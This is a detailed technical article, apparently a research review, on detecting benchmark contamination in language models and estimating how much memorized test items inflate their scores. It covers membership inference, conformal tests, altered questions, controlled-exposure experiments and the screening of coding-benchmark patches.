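None of these markers can reveal whether a model trained on copies made before the markers were added. Adding a canary, watermark or set of triggers to MMLU now would not change the many existing copies, and a model that had learned from those copies would pass every check. Randomizing the answer key later has the same defect. A model could remember 237 from the original contest problem, add 1 or 2, and match the new key only half the time, just as a model that had solved the whole problem would.

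The order of the questions is a partial exception, because every published file already has an order. An investigator can use it as a marker years later if the author happened to shuffle the questions before release. Shuffling them now would mark only future copies.

*Excess Separability* recommends another precaution, holding back a random share of the questions before publication. The held-back questions are ideal matched controls because only chance decided which questions became public. After publication, the closest substitute is to write new questions in the same style, as the makers of GSM1k did for the grade-school problems in GSM8K. That is expensive, and the new questions may not be exactly as hard as the old ones.

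## How often do these tests flag a model that never saw the answer?

Most public tests contain no randomly drawn marker, so investigators have to measure how often a detection method wrongly flags a model by running it on items the model cannot have seen. Anand did this for the prefix-completion test, in which a model receives the start of a problem and has to reproduce the rest. He tested seven small models with downloadable weights: two each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, and Olmo 3 7B. The suspected benchmark was MATH-500, and the unseen items were the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests.

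Anand scored the completions in two ways. An exact match must reproduce the missing text word for word. ROUGE-L, a looser score, measures how much of the missing text reappears in the same order, allowing for gaps. A ROUGE-L score of 0.75 or above counts as a flag.

Exact match produced no false positives in 420 trials (seven models times 60 problems) when 40% or 60% of each AIME problem was shown. When 80% was shown, it flagged 36 of the 420, or 8.6%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is missing when 80% is shown. The looser score produced more false positives, flagging 2.1% of the trials at 60% (6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B) and 13.1% at 80%.

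The control set has only 60 problems. The 6.7% is four of them, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2.6% and 16%. Even a model with no false positives in 60 problems could have a true rate of up to 6%. Pooling the seven models lowers that limit to 0.9%, but this assumes the 420 trials are independent, and an ending that one model can guess is probably easy for the others too.

The models may have seen some of the control problems in training. The 2025 contest took place before the release of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and similar versions of several of its problems were online before the contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, and on those alone exact match still flagged 6.2% of trials at 80% and none at 40% or 60%, so the pattern does not depend on the 2025 problems. AIME problems also tend to be longer than those in MATH-500, so the same cut usually leaves more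 text to reproduce. The rate of zero may therefore not hold for a benchmark of shorter problems.

### The length of the missing text

The looser score on MATH-500 depended heavily on the number of missing words. The table gives the share of problems flagged after a 60% cut.

| Words missing | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
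| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recall could produce this pattern too, since a model may remember the last six words of a problem but lose its way in the last thirty. For Olmo 3, though, prediction seems the better explanation. Anand searched two large public collections of training text for a passage from the middle of each problem. Olmo 3 completed only one of the 28 problems whose passage appeared in a collection of general web text, but 16 of the 163 whose passage appeared in neither collection. (The search used the data of an earlier Olmo model, because nobody has indexed Olmo 3's own.)

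Before the main experiment, Anand registered a prediction that stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" would explain at least 30% of the flags. They explained 21%. More often, a model can predict the ending from the earlier text of the particular problem, for instance when the problem closes with a quantity it has already defined.

The natural way to check whether an ending is predictable is to have another model attempt the same problem. Anand therefore kept a flag only if models from the other families had a median ROUGE-L below 0.5 on that problem.

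| Share of problem shown | Qwen2.5-7B, all flags | Qwen2.5-7B, flags kept | Olmo 3 7B, all flags | Olmo 3 7B, flags kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

Showing more of each problem nearly triples the raw figure for Qwen2.5-7B but barely changes the figure after the comparison. We would expect this if the extra flags came from easy endings and the flags that remain after the comparison came from memory. The smaller Qwen2.5 model also kept more flags than any model outside its family. The comparison may understate how much Qwen2.5 memorized, because four of the five comparison models were Alibaba's Qwen3 or built on Alibaba's models, and could have memorized some of the same problems. It would also miss any problem that most of the families had memorized.

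Anand recommends requiring an exact match, showing the model at most 60% of a problem, and leaving at least 15 words for it to complete. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure how strong the evidence is for a particular item.

### A test with a chosen false-positive rate

Cooper and colleagues propose a conformal test, which ranks the suspected item among items that the model has not seen. The investigator chooses the false-positive rate in advance and then follows four steps:

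1. Collect N matched controls, using the same rule that selected the suspected item except that the model cannot have seen them.
2. Choose a score, such as the probability that the model gives to the exact ending, and calculate it in the same way for the controls and the suspected item.
3. Calculate the p-value from the ranking.
4. Flag the item if the p-value is no higher than the chosen rate.

The p-value is:

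p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected item) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the suspected item itself. Without it, an item that beat every control would have a p-value of zero, which no finite set of controls could justify.

Suppose there are 99 controls and two of them score at least as high as the suspected problem. Then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, so the test flags the problem at a false-positive rate of 5% but not at 1%. To be flagged at 5%, the problem has to score strictly higher than the fifth-best control. At 1%, it has to score higher than all 99. A stricter rate, such as 0.5%, would require more controls, because the lowest possible p-value with 99 is 0.01.

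The guarantee depends on exchangeability. If the model has not seen the suspected problem, the problem's score should behave like another draw from the same distribution as the controls' scores, so every rank is equally likely. An unseen problem then has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five of the 100. Ties count against a flag, so they can only lower this chance.

No assumption about how the model works internally is necessary. If a prompt gives away part of the answer, for example, it also raises the controls' scores, and the threshold rises with them.

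In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones. Ranking passages by probability, instead of counting exact completions, allows a fairer comparison between short and long endings. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model also gave some unseen endings a probability close to 1, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues attributed 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones to memory.

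Poor controls can distort the test in either direction. If the model has seen some of them, they score too high and the test misses text the model memorized. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from the training data, and removing them raised the estimated rate of memorization at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%. If the controls are harder to predict than the suspected items, the threshold is too low and the false positive rate is higher than the stated rate.

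The actual false-positive rate also depends on which controls the investigator happens to draw, because the nominal rate is an average over all possible sets of controls. With 99 independently drawn controls and a nominal rate of 5%, the actual rate would lie between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of those sets.

### Membership inference and the problem of dates

The large body of research on membership inference shows what can happen when the controls do not match. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The usual methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the text, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it. The simplest method calculates how well the model predicts the text overall, on the theory that it should predict a text better if it was trained on it. Others adjust for how hard the text is to predict by comparing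 the model's score with another model's, or with its own score on slightly altered copies. Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, since an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones.

Researchers often report the results as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text the model has seen scores higher than a randomly chosen text it hasn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Several studies reported values above 0.7 for large language models.

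*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five such attacks on the Pythia models. The creators of Pythia's training data had set part of it aside, so the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources and period. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On Wikipedia, the best result for the largest model was 0.579. Duan and colleagues then replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training data ended. The same attack on the same model then scored 0.796.

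The model's memory had not improved. Newer articles contain new names, events and terms, so they resemble the training data less and are harder to predict. The same illusion can arise without a difference in dates. When Duan and colleagues kept only the unseen medical papers that shared few seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC of the simplest method rose from 0.506 to 0.780.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that classifiers can get such results without using a model. Their "blind" classifiers, which look only at the texts, did better than the best published methods on all eight datasets they examined. One dataset, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which the models had probably seen, and events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have seen. A simple rule that checks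 whether the latest date in a passage is before 2023 identified 52.3% of the seen passages, with 5% false positives. The best published method, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%, and a blind classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

On some of the other datasets, the blind classifiers scored higher by a fraction of a percentage point, but even a tie would cast doubt on a method, because it could have reached its score by recognizing the age or style of a text. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion from word counts on six datasets that researchers had used in more than ten papers. They recommend experiments that randomize what the model sees, for example by setting aside a random part of the data before training.

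The methods may still detect some training data. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as models repeated their training data, so a popular test question with hundreds of copies online is easier to detect than an ordinary web page.

Anand uses newer items as controls, as do Cooper and colleagues, so their results are open to the same objection. Cooper and colleagues compared articles from 2021 to 2023 with articles from 2024. If the later articles are slightly harder to predict, some of the apparent memory is only an effect of date. The problem is probably smaller for contest mathematics, where a question about divisors reads much the same in 2026 as in 2016. An investigator can check this easily by training a blind classifier on the seen and unseen items. If the classifier can tell them apart, the controls need more work.

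### Whole datasets and single problems

CoDeC, a method that judges a whole dataset at once, gives more favourable results. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes how it compares a model's predictions of an item alone with its predictions of the same item when another item from the dataset is placed before it as an example. The example usually helps with unfamiliar material because it shows the style and format. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the extra text may disrupt what it has memorized. The contamination score is the share of items that the model predicts less well with the example than without it.

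Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, while three older methods scored between 0.757 and 0.896. The unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so the age or type of the material may have made the task easier. But when Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on datasets it had not seen, the scores rose above 90% each time. The texts were the same before and after training, so a difference in date cannot explain the rise.

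A model can get a high CoDeC score without having trained on the test. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Training on related material can also raise the score. A model trained on part of MMLU scored high on MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC may therefore flag a model that practised on similar questions and learned to solve them.

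The results for single problems are much worse. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) built MathCONTA, a set of 100 problems. Half came from a public collection of mathematical web pages that four open models had trained on. Mathis wrote some of the other half and took the rest from German textbooks that were not online and from recent posts and contests. Mathis matched the two halves for topic and difficulty and copied formatting quirks from the seen problems into the unseen ones.

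Mathis tuned six kinds of detection method on 70 of the problems and tested them on the other 30. Min-K% was the most accurate when the four models' results were combined. It classified 56% correctly (95% confidence interval 48% to 64%), compared with 50% for guessing. On individual models, the best methods reached 63%, or 19 of the 30 problems, which is also not significantly better than guessing. Combining the methods by vote did not help.

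The study used too few problems to rule out a modest ability to detect exposure. Its models had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more. The four models may also have memorized little, as they solved 28% of the seen problems and 20% of the unseen ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose seen items score higher than unseen ones by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation. For a single pair of items, the AUC is about 0.53, which is almost useless. For the averages of two datasets with 1,000 independent items each, it is about 0.99. But averaging makes every consistent difference between the datasets easier to detect, so a slight mismatch in style would look just as convincing as slight memorization.

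### How many of the flags are right?

An investigator who knows a test's false-positive rate can still easily overestimate how many of its flags are correct. Suppose a model recalls 5% of a benchmark's 500 items and has never seen the rest. The test detects half of the recalled items and wrongly flags 6.7% of the unseen ones, the highest rate that Anand found for a 60% cut.

| | Items | Flagged |
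|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 25 | 12.5 |
| Never seen | 475 | 31.8 |
| Total | 500 | 44.3 |

Only 12.5 of the 44.3 expected flags are correct, or about 28%. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. The test flags 50% of recalled items and 6.7% of unseen ones, so a flag is about 7.5 times as likely for a recalled item. Multiplying the prior odds of 25 to 475 by 7.5 gives odds of about 0.39 to 1 that a flagged item was recalled, which is again about 28%.

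The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how much of the benchmark the model recalls. If it recalled half, the same test would produce about 125 correct flags and 17 false ones, a share of 88%. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% in the original example would also raise the share, to about 72%.

An investigator who can't trust the individual flags may still be able to estimate how many items the model recalls:

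share recalled = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0887 − 0.067)/(0.5 − 0.067), or 5%, as it should. But the 6.7% came from only 60 problems. The same 44 flags would imply that the model recalled about 13% of the benchmark if the true rate were 2.6%, and none of it if the true rate were 9%. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because it requires items that the model is known to recall.

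### From one item to a whole benchmark

The conformal test does not remove this difficulty, because its guarantee covers one unseen item at a time. Applied at the 5% level to 500 items that a model has never seen, it will flag about 25. The errors are also correlated, because all 500 items share the same controls. If those controls happen to score low, the threshold drops for every item.

To keep the chance of even one false flag across 500 items below 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/500, or 0.0001, for each item flagged. With 99 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so the test could never flag anything. It would need at least 9,999 controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance below 0.1% for their 5,000 Wikipedia passages would take about five million controls.

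The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more practical. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, and it remains valid when the items share one set of controls, if the unseen items are independent of one another and of the controls. The investigator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position r at which the p-value is no higher than r × 0.05/500, and flags the first r items. With 99 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which passes only if r is at least 100, so the procedure flags either at least 100 of the 500 items or none. With 999 controls, the smallest number of items it can flag, other than none, falls to ten.

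The guaranteed rate is also an average over easy and hard items. Suppose a fifth of the unseen items have short, obvious endings and a 21% chance of a false flag, while the rest have a 1% chance. The overall rate is the guaranteed 5%, but more than four-fifths of the false flags fall on the items with obvious endings. An investigator who wants to claim that a model recalled a particular problem should therefore compare that problem with controls whose missing text is about as long and as easy to guess.

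## If a model has seen the answer, how much of its score comes from recall?

Even if an investigator could identify every test question that a model had seen, they wouldn't know how much seeing those questions had raised its score, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. They would also need the score that the same model would have got if it had never been trained on them. Nobody can observe that score for a finished commercial model, since it would mean training the model again without the test.

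Suppose a model has seen 40 of the 100 questions on a test. It answers 38 of those 40 correctly and 36 of the other 60, so it scores 74%. The effect of exposure on that score depends on how many of the 40 the model could have solved without having seen them.

| Seen questions it could have solved unaided | Score without exposure | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 (easy questions) | 72% | 2 points |
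| 24 of 40 (as hard as the rest) | 60% | 14 points |
| 12 of 40 (hard questions) | 48% | 26 points |

Similarity evidence would look the same in every row. For example, we can't tell from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's completions of MATH-500 problems which ones it could have solved without recall.

Two easy ways to correct a score for leaked questions are to count them as wrong or to drop them, and these can give very different scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts them as wrong. In its tests, four base models kept writing after they had answered a test question, and another question was treated as leaked if the model wrote it out in full with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 158 of the 164 Python problems in the benchmark HumanEval, on which it had scored 100%. Counting the leaked problems as wrong reduces the score to 3.7%. Dropping them leaves it at 100%,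 because the model also solved the other six.

The GSM8K results are more informative. ERNIE leaked 80.1% of the questions, and its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2% if those all count as wrong. This implies it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the others. If the others were unseen and equally hard, exposure added only about five points to the total score, far less than the 74-point drop. But ERNIE may have seen many of the others without writing them out, in which case five points is too low.

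Dropping the leaked questions gives the right answer only if they are as hard as the rest. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose an estimate that allows for a difference:

estimated clean score = average over all questions of [p × q + (1 − p) × y]

Here p is the probability that the model saw the question, q is the probability that it would have answered correctly without having seen it, and y is 1 if it answered correctly and 0 if not. In the example with hard questions, p is 1 and q is 0.3 for the 40 seen questions, and the estimate is 48%.

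Wei and colleagues checked such estimates with the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Only one model in each pair trained on test questions, so the other shows how it would have scored without seeing them. When the leaked questions were a random selection, dropping the ones that the model had probably memorized worked well. When they were mostly hard, dropping them made the remaining test too easy, and the estimate had to include a prediction of how the model would have done on them. Both p and q are hard to obtain in practice. The detectors that supplied p were almost perfect for questions that appeared at least 64 times in the training data, but little better than guessing for questions that appeared once. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers calibrate the detectors by deliberately adding a few test questions to the training data at known rates, which outsiders can't do.

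### Altered versions of the same question

Outsiders can test for recall by changing the questions so that a stored answer no longer helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a test on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found most of the question-answer pairs in the model's training data, then rewrote 100 items by hand. A rewritten question might ask for the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest, which changes the answer but keeps the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Claude's score.

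A model that depended on stored answers should have done worse on the altered items, so the check is good evidence against a large effect from recall but weaker evidence against a small one. All three models scored higher on the altered items, which suggests those items were slightly easier. If they were five points easier and recall added three points on the originals, a model would still score two points higher on the altered items. Testing a model that had never seen CharXiv could have shown how much easier they were, but Anthropic had no way of knowing whether either competitor had seen it.

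Anthropic also found a large fraction of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, in its training data. They came mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Few MMMU-Pro questions have an obvious equivalent of the same difficulty, and those that do, which use charts and figures, are unrepresentative of the test. Anthropic therefore published no MMMU-Pro score, although it published scores for coding benchmarks after screening the solutions for signs of memorization.

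Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, state the general problem as an equation:

difference in score between original and variant = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty

A harder variant can make a model that never saw the original look contaminated, and an easier one can hide real recall. This difference in difficulty can be large even when only the wording changes. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases, according to a reanalysis that Opoku and Banahene cite.

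Altered coding tasks are even harder to match to the originals in difficulty. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are consistent with training aimed at the original tasks. But without results from a model known to be unfamiliar with those tasks, we can't tell how much of each drop occurred because the altered tasks are harder.

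To measure how much the rewriting itself changed difficulty, Opoku and Banahene wrote questions that had never been public and rewrote them in the same way as the test questions. Any gap between the two versions of these controls must come from the rewriting. They then audited five open models on 200 questions from each of GSM8K and the science test ARC-Challenge, and found no advantage on the original wording that pointed to exposure. But the audit could easily have missed one. In simulations, their rule for declaring contamination detected a ten-point advantage in only 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, mainly because the control sets were small.

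Paraphrases have a more basic weakness because training on a question can also raise a model's accuracy on rewordings of it. Opoku and Banahene demonstrated this by fine-tuning four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 GSM8K questions and comparing the results with 100 questions they had left out. Accuracy rose 25 points more on the leaked questions than on the others, and 19 points more on paraphrases that the models had never seen. An audit that compares an original with its paraphrase detects only the remaining six points, so it misses about 76% of the effect (95% interval, 50% to 113%). For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, accuracy rose more on the paraphrases than on the leaked wording, so the audit's estimate would have had the wrong sign.

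The paraphrases kept each question's numbers and answer, so a model that recognized the question could still use what it had stored. The altered CharXiv items avoid this weakness because their answers changed. A model that learned a method from a leaked solution would do well on both versions, but a method that still works with new details counts as reasoning.

### New problems and new options

A more thorough approach is to write new problems, as the makers of GSM1k did for GSM8K and as security researchers do with hacking challenges. According to Opoku and Banahene, some families of models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others showed almost no difference. This comparison also detects familiarity with GSM8K's typical phrasing and problem types, which paraphrased problems preserve.

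New problems can differ from old ones far more than variants do. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on the newer DeepSWE. Memorization of the older benchmark could explain the drop, but a small model might well fail every DeepSWE task without having memorized anything, because the solutions are longer. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the reference solutions average 730 changed lines in DeepSWE, compared with 361 in SWE-bench Pro and 13 in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, scored 70% on DeepSWE.

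ConStat, a 2024 method by Dekoninck and colleagues, uses other models to correct for such differences. It compares a suspected model with reference models on both the public benchmark and a reference benchmark that measures a similar ability. Suppose reference models that score 60% on the reference benchmark usually score 70% on the public one. A suspected model that scores 60% and 82% then has an unexplained advantage of 12 points. This works even if the two benchmarks differ in difficulty, because the difference also affects the reference models' scores. However, the reference models must not have been exposed to the public benchmark. If exposure had raised their public scores by five points, the suspected model's true advantage would be 17 points. Differences in training can also produce an advantage without exposure, for instance if the suspected model had more practice with the public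 benchmark's format.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, blocked recall without writing new questions by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. A model that merely associates a question with a stored answer won't find that answer in the list. To choose correctly, it has to reject every other option. Across 16 models, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%.

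Recall does not explain the whole drop. Several models scored below chance, but a model guessing at random without a stored answer would have scored at chance. These models must have tended to choose a plausible wrong option over rejecting all the options, and a model can do that whether or not it has seen the test. Models trained specifically for reasoning had much smaller drops.

The comparison with private questions is better evidence. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same change to the public benchmark MMLU and to UNED-Access, a private set of questions. Accuracy fell further on MMLU, which suggests that recall accounts for part of the drop there. But the models had scored slightly higher on the private questions before the change, so the two sets were not equally hard, and that difference could also affect the size of the drop.

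### Experiments that control exposure

Researchers who train their own models can decide which questions each model sees. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) did this with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, putting some into the training data up to 144 times and holding others back. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model size (parameters) | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
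|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about six points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. But each model in these runs trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount Chinchilla's developers recommended (known as "Chinchilla-optimal"). Developers now use far more, and Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times as many tokens per parameter.

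More training on other text can erase the gain. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question made no detectable difference. In another run, they included the copies only in an early stage of training, and after five further Chinchilla amounts of new text, even questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage. They also added four copies of several benchmarks to the training of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Completing 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

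These results make it plausible that a few early copies of a test have little effect on a large modern model. Copies of popular tests, however, are scattered throughout the training data, and Bordt and colleagues found that questions repeated throughout training tended to have the strongest effect. Exposure late in training also leaves the model less time to forget. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French models, reports that late leakage of complete test sets substantially affected their final scores.

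A model may also retain more than its score reflects. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP (short Python exercises). For comparison, they also trained clean versions without the copies. By the end of this training, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over the clean ones. The researchers then trained both versions further on practice problems that did not include the test questions, and the advantage returned. It was more than two points in nearly every case and reached four in the smallest model.

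The effect of the leak depended on the kind of further training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also did somewhat better on related tests that had not leaked, so some of what they had gained from the leak was more general than stored answers. This distinction is tentative because the differences are small and the error margins leave out the variation between training runs. But the results are a good reason to check the finished model as well as the base model.

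Most of these experiments used small models and short answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests that require the model to write out a solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores hardly changed with up to ten copies but rose steeply at around 100, which for the largest model is about 2% of the training text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores dropped to almost zero. Nearly all of the score here came from recall, because models this small could not solve the problems at all.

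Reciting a long solution is fragile, because one wrong token can take the model off the memorized path. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens as:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T¹⁻ᵅ − 1)/(1 − α))

E is the uncertainty that remains at every token, A is the extra uncertainty at the start, and α is the rate at which it fades. If E is 0.01 and A is zero, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. If E is zero, A is 0.5 and α is 2, the probability levels off at about 61% as solutions get longer. Heavy contamination moves a model towards the second case.

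Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, has a similar effect. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but reduced those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

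Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason, but they had no models that could both recall and reason. A strong model might work through a problem in its own words and then give a memorized answer, such as 237. A higher temperature might not change such a short answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because it overwrote what the models had memorized. This seems to contradict Kocyigit and Yildirim, whose fine-tuning brought the leaked information back. But Kocyigit and Yildirim used only five copies, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw the harm only above ten.

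### Training on similar questions

A model can also learn from training items that resemble test items without copying them, which researchers call soft contamination. One team searched Olmo 3's published training data for "semantic duplicates", texts that state or solve the same problem in different words. They covered 1% of the base model's data and all of the data for its later training as an assistant. For instance, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. The team found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they examined. Many of these duplicates probably have nothing to do with the tests, since programmers often write up standard exercises like flattening a list.

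To measure the effect, the team used MuSR, a reasoning test based on stories such as murder mysteries, because they found nothing like it in Olmo 3's data. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 examples, including 500 that reworded half of the MuSR questions. The resulting model scored 16.9 points higher on that half than a model fine-tuned on clean examples, and 11.4 points higher on the other half, which it had not seen in any form. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Olmo 3 did not improve on a different test based on detective stories.

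The 11.4 points can't come from recalling particular questions. If the two halves of the test were alike, only about 5.5 of the 16.9 points depended on having seen the questions. The rest came from skill at a narrow kind of problem. That skill counts as reasoning under the definition used here, but anyone who took the MuSR score as a measure of reasoning about stories in general would overestimate the model.

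The balance between recall and skill varies with the test and the training material. When the team fine-tuned the assistant version of Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of the MBPP exercises, accuracy rose from 46% to 63% on those exercises but reached only 49% on the other half, so the gain was mostly recall. Training on rewritten versions of the exercises raised accuracy on both halves to about 54%, while training on rewritten logic puzzles from another benchmark, ZebraLogic, barely helped. The amount of duplicated material in the MuSR experiment may also be too high for most tests, because the researchers based it on how often they found duplicates of MBPP exercises, and few kinds of problem are as common as simple Python functions.

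The model would also do well on new questions in the same style, so they would not expose its gain on the unseen half of MuSR. That is the correct result for an investigator measuring recall. An investigator who wants to know how well the model reasons in general needs a different test of the same ability, such as the second set of detective stories.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaked answers were the main reason that models reach the top of a benchmark, private benchmarks should stay useful for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level yet reached, that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores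 divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is 0.78 when the difference is half a standard error and 0.02 when it is two standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and public and private benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to detect even a large difference. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

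Saturation is also a poor measure of recall. Exposure could add ten points to every model's score on a public benchmark without changing the differences between models. A private benchmark can saturate because the models have mastered the task, or because their developers trained them on similar questions, as in the MuSR experiment. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimization for a familiar format narrows the differences between models even when no questions leak. They advise against relying on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful. Their results support that advice but don't show that exposure has no effect on public scores.

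## Can the record of a test run show how an answer was reached?

Scores on altered or private questions can suggest that recall raised a model's result, but they can't show which answers it recalled. To find those answers, an evaluator has to examine individual test runs. In a coding test, each run has two records, the patch and the log. The patch is the submitted solution, which lists the lines of code the model added and removed. The log contains the commands the model ran, the files and web pages it read, its successive edits and any reasoning it wrote down.

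An evaluator can compare the model's patch with the gold patch and look for shared details that the task did not require. The log also shows when the model first wrote a detail from the gold patch, and whether anything it had read by then contained that detail.

The log of a run can support a different conclusion from the patch. In one run that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview worked out its own solution to a SWE-bench problem, then built and tested it. It seemed to remember the gold patch only at the end, and it submitted a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the gold patch. An evaluator who saw only the submitted patch would probably conclude that the model had relied on memory, but the log suggests that it could have solved the problem without doing so.

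### Anthropic's screening of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. The problems and their fixes are public, so Anthropic screened the patches for signs of memorization in four steps:

1. A Claude model acts as an auditor. It compares each patch with the gold patch and gives a probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorized. Copied code counts if there were other ways to write it, as do distinctive comments. The auditor has instructions to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
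2. A separate rule flags patches that repeat a substantial part of the gold patch's comments word for word.
3. If either check flags any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic drops the problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic then scores every model again on the remaining problems.

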